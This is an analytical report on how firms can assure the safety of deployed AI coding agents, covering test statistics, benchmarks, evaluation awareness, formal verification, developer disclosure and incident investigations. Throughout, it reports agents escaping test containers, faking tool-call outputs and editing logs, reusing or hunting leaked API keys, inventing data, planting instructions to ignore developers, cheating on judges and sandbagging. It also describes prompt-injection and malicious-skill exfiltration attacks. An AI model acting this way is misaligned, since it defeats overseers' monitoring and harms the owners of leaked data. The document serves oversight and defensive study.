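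The argument is therefore weakest where it predicts that the agent won't misuse the exits it has. Two kinds of trial bear on that prediction. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) plants hostile text in software projects and counts an attack as successful only when the attacker's server receives the data. It records separately whether the agent noticed anything suspicious. If the agent tries to send a key and the network blocks it, the run supports the safety case's sub-claim about exits but counts against its sub-claim about behaviour. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests requests that look like normal work. In one task, the user asks the agent to copy a file of important clients into an outside web portal to complete a data "sync".

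Detection is the next weakest part. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes a February 2026 demonstration by the security company Mitiga, whose researchers published a skill disguised as a testing utility and inflated its download count. Once a developer installed and activated it, the skill sent the project's entire code to an outside server and left the audit log empty. Even a complete log of the agent's actions wouldn't have been enough, because the agent was doing what the developer had asked. The developer's firm would also need to know which files the skill should read and where it should send data.

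Barrett and colleagues' own case is far from finished. They list 18 defeaters, many of them open, and one is that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target. They also mark most of the evidence for their checks on the agent's code as still to be gathered. They don't count anything the agent writes as evidence, including its tests and its descriptions of changes, unless somebody confirms it independently.

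### What 3,000 clean runs prove

If the coding agent leaks a secret on a share *p* of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* trial runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest leak rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to plan how many runs an agent test needs. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact formula at 90% confidence, where about 45 runs without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%.

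With 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.1%. An agent that leaked at that rate would leak about 100 times in 100,000 tasks. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish that from a rate of 0.1%. A single leak during the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Testing of this kind is impractical when the safety target is very strict. If the robot maker's agent performs 5,000 tasks in three months, and the chance of any unacceptable harm in that time must stay below 1 in 10,000, then the rate per task must be below 1 in 50 million. Showing that would take about 150 million clean runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a general version of this limit. For any scoring rule and any maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied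 the prompts are. A claim that harm is very rare must therefore also rest on evidence besides testing, such as a physical limit on the robot or a permission the agent lacks.

### When even that bound fails

The 3/*n* bound assumes that each run is an independent sample of the agent's future work, but test runs often are not. The firm might reach 3,000 runs by running 30 tasks 100 times each. If the agent nearly always behaves the same way on a given task, the firm has in effect only 30 independent samples, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

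An agent's real work also drifts away from the work it was tested on. Suppose 99% of the real work resembles the trials and causes no leaks, while 1% involves an unfamiliar package that leads to a leak one time in five. The overall leak rate is then 0.2%, twice the supposed maximum of 0.1%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates based on clean runs depend on modelling assumptions that audits don't test.

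An attacker who adapts weakens the argument more than either of these. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses an attacker who waits until the system has passed its assessment before acting. For example, a package's developer could publish harmless versions until the firm approves its agent, then add hostile text to the next version. Before approval, the test results are identical to those of a system that nobody is attacking, so no analysis of them can reveal the plan.

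Singh calculates the extra harm. If a clean system passes with probability *c*, then does *H* tasks without further inspection, and the attack raises the failure rate from *p* to *v*, the expected number of extra failures is

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × *c*.

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing a test, is deployed on 1,000 tasks only if it passes, and never leaks unless attacked. If it is attacked on every task and each attack has a one-in-five chance of causing a leak, the expected number of leaks is 190. A stricter test doesn't reduce this number as long as clean systems still pass it equally often.

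In experiments with a simulated banking agent, attacks that began only after approval caused about two extra security violations per four tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which is long out of date, but the formula doesn't depend on the model. Monitoring the agent after approval, and withdrawing approval when violations built up, reduced violations from 12 to about 4 per 24 planned tasks against an attacker who could see the monitor's rule and running score. One drawback was that the agent completed fewer tasks.

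### Twelve models on four benchmarks

A firm choosing a model needs to know whether published safety benchmarks agree about which models are safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) compares twelve models on four of these benchmarks. AgentHarm covers harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether agents break legal or ethical rules to reach a performance target. In the results below, a higher percentage means less safe.

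| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
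| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement among four safety rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. For the eleven models with complete results, *W* was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so these agreed less than chance would usually produce. Grok 4.20 ranked as the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

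Some of this disagreement may come from the measurements. Ten of the eleven ranked models scored 0% on InjecAgent, so its results are hardly useful for ranking them. AgentHarm used only 50 samples per model, so GPT-5.4's score of 4% has a confidence interval of 1% to 13%, and most of the differences between models' AgentHarm scores could be noise.

The AgentDojo column is harder to accept. It shows planted instructions working on Claude Opus 4.6 every time, although they never worked in Anthropic's own coding test. Li and colleagues explain this by saying that highly capable models follow every instruction, including planted ones. A reversed scale would produce the same pattern, and correcting it would turn the study's strongest disagreement, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, into agreement. The study is a good reason not to rely on a single benchmark, but the 0.10 figure shouldn't carry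 much weight until someone repeats the AgentDojo runs.

### What no benchmark covers

Li and colleagues also catalogued 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour. None focuses mainly on robustness, meaning whether an agent stays safe when someone rephrases a request or when small errors build up over a long plan. None checks its results against records of real incidents, and 34 of the 40 use simplified sandboxes.

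No benchmark tests whether safety instructions survive when software shortens an agent's history. An employee might tell a coding agent never to publish clients' names. If the shortened history omits that instruction, the agent could later publish one with no attacker involved. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents lost such instructions and then took destructive actions. They recommend following each agent over at least ten sessions, which would also show whether its behaviour drifts as its memory fills up.

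Nine benchmarks test groups of agents, all in sandboxes with limited tools. AgentLeak, the one that bears directly on the firm's claim, found that auditing only final outputs missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents also leaked data through messages to each other and through shared memory. If the coding agent later hands part of its work to another agent, trials of the coding agent alone won't cover this new way for data to leak.

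### Models that recognise a test

Models can increasingly detect tests. If they behave better when they do, the results will understate the risk. Suppose the coding agent recognises 90% of its trials and never leaks in those. Only 300 of its 3,000 clean runs are then evidence about normal use, and the upper bound on its leak rate rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to something it chose to do, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company didn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

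A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, then added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single environment. Telling a model about a test also differs from letting it work this out, because the added line may act as a reminder to behave.

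Other evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. In its hazardous episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the time when it did not. The episodes where it mentioned a test may differ in other ways, though, and in one of them the model wrote that refusing might be the correct behaviour but then carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

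Part of the conflict may come from treating different abilities as one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring whether open models recognise a test, and found that only 1 of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. A model can detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and carry on as before. A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, as when Anthropic's models attacked real companies that they took for part of an exercise.

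When a current model recognizes that it is being tested, this probably changes some results, but nobody has measured well by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging matters most when a safety case argues that an agent is too weak to cause a certain harm. Barrett and colleagues took such an argument from Google DeepMind, whose case for Gemini 2.5 rests on the model's limited ability to act stealthily and to understand its own situation. A model that hid those abilities would pass the tests. Barrett and colleagues expect to remove that part of their case and rely on controls that would work even against a skilled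 agent.

CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, the UK's AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That finding is a year old and covers much weaker models, so it offers little reassurance about current ones. UK AISI also tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, that month. It also counts cases of models cheating during tests, but treats those counts as minimums because its monitor may miss some.

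For the accounting firm, sandbagging is a smaller worry than test recognition. The firm's safety argument doesn't depend on the coding agent being incompetent, and hiding an ability to write exploits wouldn't unblock an exit from the sandbox. Sandbagging would become a serious problem if the firm had relaxed the sandbox because a test suggested that the agent couldn't break out.

### Changes after approval

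Test results describe the system that was tested. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a rule that evidence from one deployment never transfers automatically to another. Suppliers can't easily follow this rule, because they keep improving a model while others evaluate it. For example, METR (2026) observed an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model in November.

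Barrett and colleagues tie their claim to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. After any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not add it to the product until it passes the checks again. The accounting firm could do the same, choosing its checks to suit the change. If it added a tool, it would look for new ways the agent could get out. If it changed the model, it would repeat the behavioural trials, because a model can improve at coding and still react differently to a malicious package.

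Memory doesn't fit this scheme well, because the agent's notes may change every day and the firm can't run 3,000 trials each morning. The firm could wipe the notes regularly, let the agent write only certain kinds of entry, or run a few trials on a copy of the current memory. Each option either makes the agent less useful or gives weaker evidence than the original approval was based on.

Reusing old results would save work, but it has limits. *agent-risk* (2026) proves that in some conditions no number of runs can certify a changed agent, because the possible error in predicting harm is at least as large as the safety margin. The firm then has to accept a wider margin or find a different kind of evidence.

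### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system obeys a stated rule. Tests check only some of an agent's runs, but a proof can cover every possible run, including those in which an attacker has manipulated the model into misbehaving.

A simple rule could forbid the coding agent from contacting any outside address after it opens a file on the list of secrets. A policy gate like Jing's could enforce this with a flag that is initially off and turns on when the agent opens a listed file. While the flag is on, the gate refuses every outside connection. The proof starts from the fact that no secret has left before the first call. Each call the gate permits keeps this true, because either the agent hasn't read a secret yet or the call doesn't go outside. Therefore, no secret leaves after any number of calls, whatever the model writes.

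*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. On a customer service benchmark, agents without the system made at least 33 tool calls that the rules forbade. With it they made none, and their success at the tasks didn't change significantly. When the system refuses a call, it can search for a similar one that serves the user's purpose and prove that the rules permit it.

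Every such guarantee has conditions. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assumes that an attacker can't bypass the gate or change its rules. The gate must also be able to detect the relevant actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the point where software enforces a rule determines which actions it can block. A gate that checks only the command that starts a script may miss a connection the script makes later. The coding agent's flag can also fail if the agent copies a key into its notes and the flag resets overnight, because the agent can then send the key the next morning.

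Errors in the gate's own code would also undermine the guarantee. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed permission systems for agents and found 11 whose rules had some formal basis, but none whose developers had verified the code that enforces the rules. This gap looks fixable because the enforcement code is usually a small part of an agent.

Getting the rules right is much harder. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of only 24.8 to 34.2% of ordinary-language descriptions when translating them into a formal planning language. A proof based on a bad translation is still valid, but it proves a different property from the one intended.

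Some rules may be impossible to translate adequately into a formal policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that "do not share sensitive data" cannot be expressed in formal policy languages, because what counts as sensitive depends on context. A client's name is harmless in a testimonial on the firm's website but confidential in a list of overdue accounts. The gate can check whether a file is on a list, but not whether a new sentence on a public page gives away which client is about to be sold. That takes judgement, which is what the firm wanted the language model to provide. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also notes that a correctly enforced policy can still leave gaps in safety.

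Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't guarantee that agents will complete their tasks safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. LEANGUARD's better result suggests that giving agents useful feedback after a refusal may help, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, including this one.

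### Is layered evidence enough?

Supporters of a practical approach argue that no single piece of evidence has to be conclusive. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) describes layers of safeguards for a coding agent fixing a bug. The sandbox has no network access, commands that upload code need human approval, and a monitor looks for suspicious use of credentials. An alert automatically undoes the agent's changes. The agent must also leave a chain of evidence, such as the exact changes to each file and the output of the tests it ran, so that a reviewer doesn't have to trust its summary.

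Evidence about an agent's safety continues to grow after approval, so a safety case that changes with new facts is better than a fixed certificate. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before use, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents, and each can correct the others. Anthropic, for example, raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in its security tests became known.

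This argument is convincing for limited uses. If the accounting firm keeps client records away from its coding agent, the worst likely leak might be a key that costs $200 to replace. The 3,000 clean runs can't rule out 100 leaks over 100,000 tasks, but those leaks would then cost $20,000, which the firm might reasonably accept. It could not accept the same rate for tax records, because it can't make leaked records private again. The case therefore depends more on limiting what the agent can damage when the evidence about its behaviour is weaker.

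The combined miss rate of several layers also depends on whether they fail independently. Three layers that each miss 5% of leaks would together miss only 1 in 8,000 if their failures were unrelated. But if 1% of leaks can get past all three for a shared reason, such as a mistake in the host computer's settings, the combined miss rate is at least 1 in 100. Barrett and colleagues make independence a condition of their argument and list a possible shared weakness as an open defeater.

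Critics reply that highly capable agents make these shared failures more likely because such agents can look for them, as OpenAI's did when they broke out of their test. A stronger agent may also recognise more of its tests, and if it misbehaved after approval, it would defeat a one-off assessment just as Singh's patient attacker would. The damage would be hard to limit if the agent could break into other companies.

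Continued monitoring is the natural way to address the limits of testing, but it may become less dependable as models improve. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

Supporters can answer that a capable model is still harmless without access, and that a proof about permissions holds however clever the model is. This is right as long as the proof's assumptions hold, but a model that can exploit unknown flaws in the gate or the operating system could make those assumptions false. Restricting such a model's access tightly enough may be safe, but it gives up most of what people would pay for. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem in their fictional company. They changed the question for its managers from whether to deploy the coding agent to whether to pay for the controls and evidence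 that a deployment decision would need.

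## What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

Much of the evidence the accounting firm needs for its safety case belongs to other companies, and most publish little of it. Outside investigators can see more when a developer invites them in, but the developer still decides what to show them.

### Thirty agents and 45 fields

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the public could learn about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates found by AI search tools. To qualify, an agent had to plan towards a broad goal, handle new tasks and change things through its tools. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be popular or come from a significant developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion, and the public had to be able to use it for general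 work without programming.

The 30 agents on the final list are 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 business platforms. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering its design, the company behind it, the user's control over it, how it behaves on the web, and its safety. They relied on public information and didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four.

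Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, for a total of 240 across all the agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Business platforms had the largest share of safety fields without public information (66%), and chat assistants had the smallest (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

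| What the developer made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| Use of a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| Safety evaluations of the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own safety evaluations are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, a customer can at best read about the underlying model. Nearly all the agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so evaluators can learn a lot by studying a few models. It also means a flaw in one model can affect many products. But testing a model alone doesn't cover the tools, memory and permissions that a builder adds.

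### What missing information means

A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. They searched in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed documents in other languages. A company may also run good tests without publishing them.

Silence is still weak evidence. Suppose a share *s* of builders have tested their agents well, and a share *d* of those publish the results. Among the builders that publish nothing, the share with good tests is

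*s*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *sd*).

If 60% of developers have good tests and only half of those publish them, 43% of the developers that publish nothing still have good tests. A customer who sees no results should therefore become more doubtful, but can't conclude much about a particular product. The customer also has no assurance, because nobody outside the company can examine the evidence.

A partial disclosure can leave customers almost as badly off as no disclosure. HubSpot, which makes business software, had a security firm penetration-test its Breeze agents. Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results, so a customer knows the agents were tested but not whether the test included hostile emails.

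### Disclosures since the Index

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page covers the same 2025 edition, which describes agents as of 31 December 2025, so its counts are nearly a year old. Later evidence covers only a few large developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about monitoring their models' written reasoning. It credits OpenAI as the first to report, in a normal model release, how much reading that reasoning helps a monitor. Model developers in general may be becoming less transparent. Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers subjects such as training data and computing power, have fallen over time, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

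OpenAI has become more open about its agents' misbehaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a voluntary disclosure process that the company announced on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer.

In one of the six incidents, an unreleased model put instructions to ignore developer messages in summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for other people's API keys and then made up earnings data it couldn't find. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) cites a further OpenAI report, published on 25 September, about an agent that had reached an outside chatbot.

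OpenAI promised this process only after outsiders exposed an undisclosed incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident. The researchers succeeded because the wiki kept records that OpenAI didn't control. They would not have had such records if the agents had written only on OpenAI's own systems.

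### Who holds the evidence

An agent such as the accounting firm's usually depends on several companies, each with a different part of the evidence.

| Party | Evidence it holds | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training records, tests of the model, requests sent to its service | What the firm's credentials open, and what the firm allows |
| Agent builder | Scaffolding, standing instructions, tests of the complete agent | How the developer trained the model, and how each customer will use the agent |
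| Tool provider | The tool's code and the calls it received | What the agent read before it made a call |
| Deploying organisation | Credentials, permissions, the employee's request, effects on its own systems | The model's training and the other companies' unpublished tests |

Each party can reasonably think another has done the checking. The model developer expects the builder to test the complete agent, since only the builder knows which tools it has. The builder points to the developer's published safety tests. The tool provider accepts any call with a valid credential, assuming the customer chose whom to give it to. The accounting firm sees a security certificate on the builder's website and assumes somebody has tested the agent with hostile emails.

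HubSpot automatically chooses the OpenAI model that runs its agents, while its customers choose what an agent does and whether its actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use and its customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot holds certificates such as SOC 2, which concerns a firm's controls for protecting customers' data, but an auditor could find those controls in order without checking whether a planted instruction can misdirect the agent.

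Specialists can make similar mistakes, as the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access showed.

Some developers now check agents after customers deploy them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that the service can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The review also runs separately from the agent's work, so a harmful action may take effect before the service responds. An agent builder that dropped its own checks because of this service would be relying on a safeguard that OpenAI doesn't treat as complete.

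### Records for reconstructing an action

Suppose the accounting firm's client list appears on its public website. To find out why, an investigator would need to know which agent published it, what that agent was allowed to do, who gave it the task and what it did.

The website's log shows only which credential was used, so identifying the agent is difficult if several programs share one. Agents can also obtain credentials that belong to others. OpenAI says that in AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Anyone who relied on the token alone would have blamed the wrong agent.

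Giving each agent its own identity, proved by a secret cryptographic key, would prevent much of this confusion. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends SPIFFE, an existing standard that gives such identities to running programs. The paper reports that companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one, although most belong to ordinary software.

Websites also have trouble identifying visiting agents. Six of the 30 agents in the Index present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish stable details by which a site can recognise them. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. It attaches a code made with a secret key, and the website checks the code against OpenAI's public key. This proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the website still needs OpenAI's records to learn which user the agent was acting for.

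The investigator also needs to know which permissions the agent had when it acted, since they may have changed later. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard record of what an agent can access, remember, change and pass on to others, and of what its owner can prove afterwards. Companies could share this record without revealing prompts or confidential documents. For deployed agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar disclosure that would lapse after any material change.

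An employee may ask one agent to update a website, and that agent may pass part of the job to another. A record of each handover should show who gave the task, to whom, and with what limits. The A2A protocol, which Google published in 2025, lets agents find one another and share work. Each agent publishes a card listing its abilities and login requirements. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that A2A still lacks delegation records that outsiders can verify cryptographically. They describe another design, ARIA, that would create a separate, cryptographically verifiable record of each handover.

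| Purpose | Standard or proposal | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Prove which program is acting | SPIFFE | Mature standard for ordinary software |
| Prove to a website which agent is visiting | Signed web requests | 1 of 30 agents |
| Let agents share tasks | A2A | 6 of 30 agents, all on business platforms |
| Record permissions | AgentRiskBOM | Proposal from June 2026 |
| Show the user each action and the reasoning behind it | No common format | 10 of 30 agents give detailed records |

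The adoption counts come from Staufer and colleagues. In 2026, NIST started a project on the identity and authorisation of agents, so official US guidance may follow.

### Logs that an agent can't falsify

Logging software can make later changes to a log easy to detect by adding a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone alters an old entry, its code and the codes after it no longer match. An investigator can see the tampering, provided someone else has kept a copy of the latest code.

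Protecting a log with codes doesn't help if an entry was false from the start, because the codes would preserve the false entry unchanged. In the incident at OpenAI, agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that ran their tool calls. The transcript then showed one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found such faked calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the faked calls it found were small experiments, though more skilful fakes would have been harder to spot.

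Some agents also edited logs stored inside their containers, but this had no effect on the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded them elsewhere. The safest log therefore comes from a separate system that the agent can't reach. Investigators can also compare it with records from other parties. If the accounting firm's log shows no upload at 3 a.m. but the website's host received one, the firm's log is wrong or incomplete.

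### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August 2026. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR took no payment, but it accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 of them.

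The original plan was for a single two-day visit, on which the investigators worked with about 280 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They later tested how complete this set was by picking random messages from the agents' message board and checking whether the set included the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third and last visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The combined total of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators did not learn until that visit that agents had successfully faked tool calls.

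OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private version had more than 100, and it withheld details of how it had trained the main model. METR was allowed to say whether the cuts mattered. It stated that the report notes any other cuts important to its conclusions, but readers have to trust METR on this. METR also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it made judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

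The investigators also depended on OpenAI for analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One copy of the model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR says people could not have done the work in six days without AI. Using another company's model would have removed one conflict of interest, but that model might have made similar mistakes.

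METR also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR therefore couldn't change the conditions to see whether the model behaved differently, a test Anthropic did run on Mythos 5.

### How independent was it?

In a letter to OpenAI, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) criticised the company for dictating the terms and providing data from a single week. METR's account largely supports this, since nearly all of its transcripts dated from 7 July or later. But OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them far more data than on the first visit, which made the report less favourable to OpenAI's agents. The investigation provides good evidence about how the agents behaved that week, but almost none about whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, because nobody had permission to examine that question.

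The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

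Investigators could learn less in future even if developers give them full access. METR learned about the agents' motives mainly from their written reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour.

Other outside checks have had different terms. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR (2026) also reviewed part of a risk report Anthropic wrote about its own models. In September, TechFeed relayed news that Anthropic had also asked METR to investigate its agents' break-ins.

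### Confidentiality or compulsory access

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full account of an attack can teach others how to repeat it, especially if the flaws still exist. METR left out the names of some outside services because nobody had yet publicly connected them with the incident. Agents can also learn from publications. OpenAI's agents planned much of their cheating around the ExploitGym paper's description of its judge. If a company disclosed how it trains its models, competitors could copy the methods without paying for the research.

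These are mainly reasons against publishing everything, but much weaker reasons to exclude an investigator who has promised secrecy. METR's team read unredacted reasoning on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI checked the text before the public saw it. Some risk remains because each additional person with access could leak information or become a target for spies. A regulator that collected reports of unfixed flaws from every developer would be a very attractive target. Investigators can reduce the risk by working at the company and taking few records away.

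The case for compulsory access rests on the conflict of interest in a voluntary system. A developer can exclude the question of whether it was careless, or say nothing, as OpenAI did about the wiki. Companies that disclose may suffer for it, since they attract lawsuits and letters from senators while quieter competitors look safer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that US transparency laws don't cover these events. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also calls for mandatory national safety requirements, though a company can support such requirements and still prefer narrow ones.

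A rule requiring builders to publish their tests would also make silence more informative. In the earlier example, 43% of the silent builders had tested their agents well. If the rule led 95% of the builders with good tests to publish them, only about 7% of the silent ones would have good tests. The accounting firm could then reasonably avoid any agent whose builder published nothing.

Opponents of compulsory access can argue that people tell more to investigators their company has invited. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. Staff who feared a penalty might say only what their lawyers had approved, and a company might keep fewer records if investigators could demand them. Compulsory access would therefore need to include a duty to keep records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats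 enforcement and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices, so a system could compel companies to report while letting individual employees do so anonymously. Anonymous reports might reveal cases that managers would rather hide, but investigators would find it harder to ask follow-up questions.

The case for compulsory access is stronger for the most serious incidents, because those harmed are often outsiders, such as Hugging Face, who never agreed to the developer's tests and can't see its records. A small builder whose agent made a harmless mistake shouldn't have to host investigators for six days. A short standard record of the agent's permissions and actions would probably be enough.

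## What laws, standards and liability rules cover and leave out

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require evidence that developers outside the EU mostly share voluntarily. The year's worst unintended attacks began while models were still being tested, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's power covers models at that stage.

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model. One of its agents gets out of the test, breaks into an accounting firm and copies the clients' tax records without being told to. The answers to four basic questions depend largely on where the firm and the developer are.

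| Question | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to assess the agent beforehand? | The developer, if the AI Act covers the model at this stage | Large developers in California, for catastrophic risks only | Nobody, under any AI-specific law |
| Who has to report the break-in? | The accounting firm, and the developer if the Act applies | The accounting firm, and the developer in narrow cases | The accounting firm |
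| Who may investigate? | The Commission's AI Office if the Act applies, plus police and data protection authorities | The FBI and state attorneys general | Police and the data protection regulator |
| Who pays? | Whoever a national court finds at fault | Whoever a court finds at fault, usually under state law | Whoever a court finds at fault |

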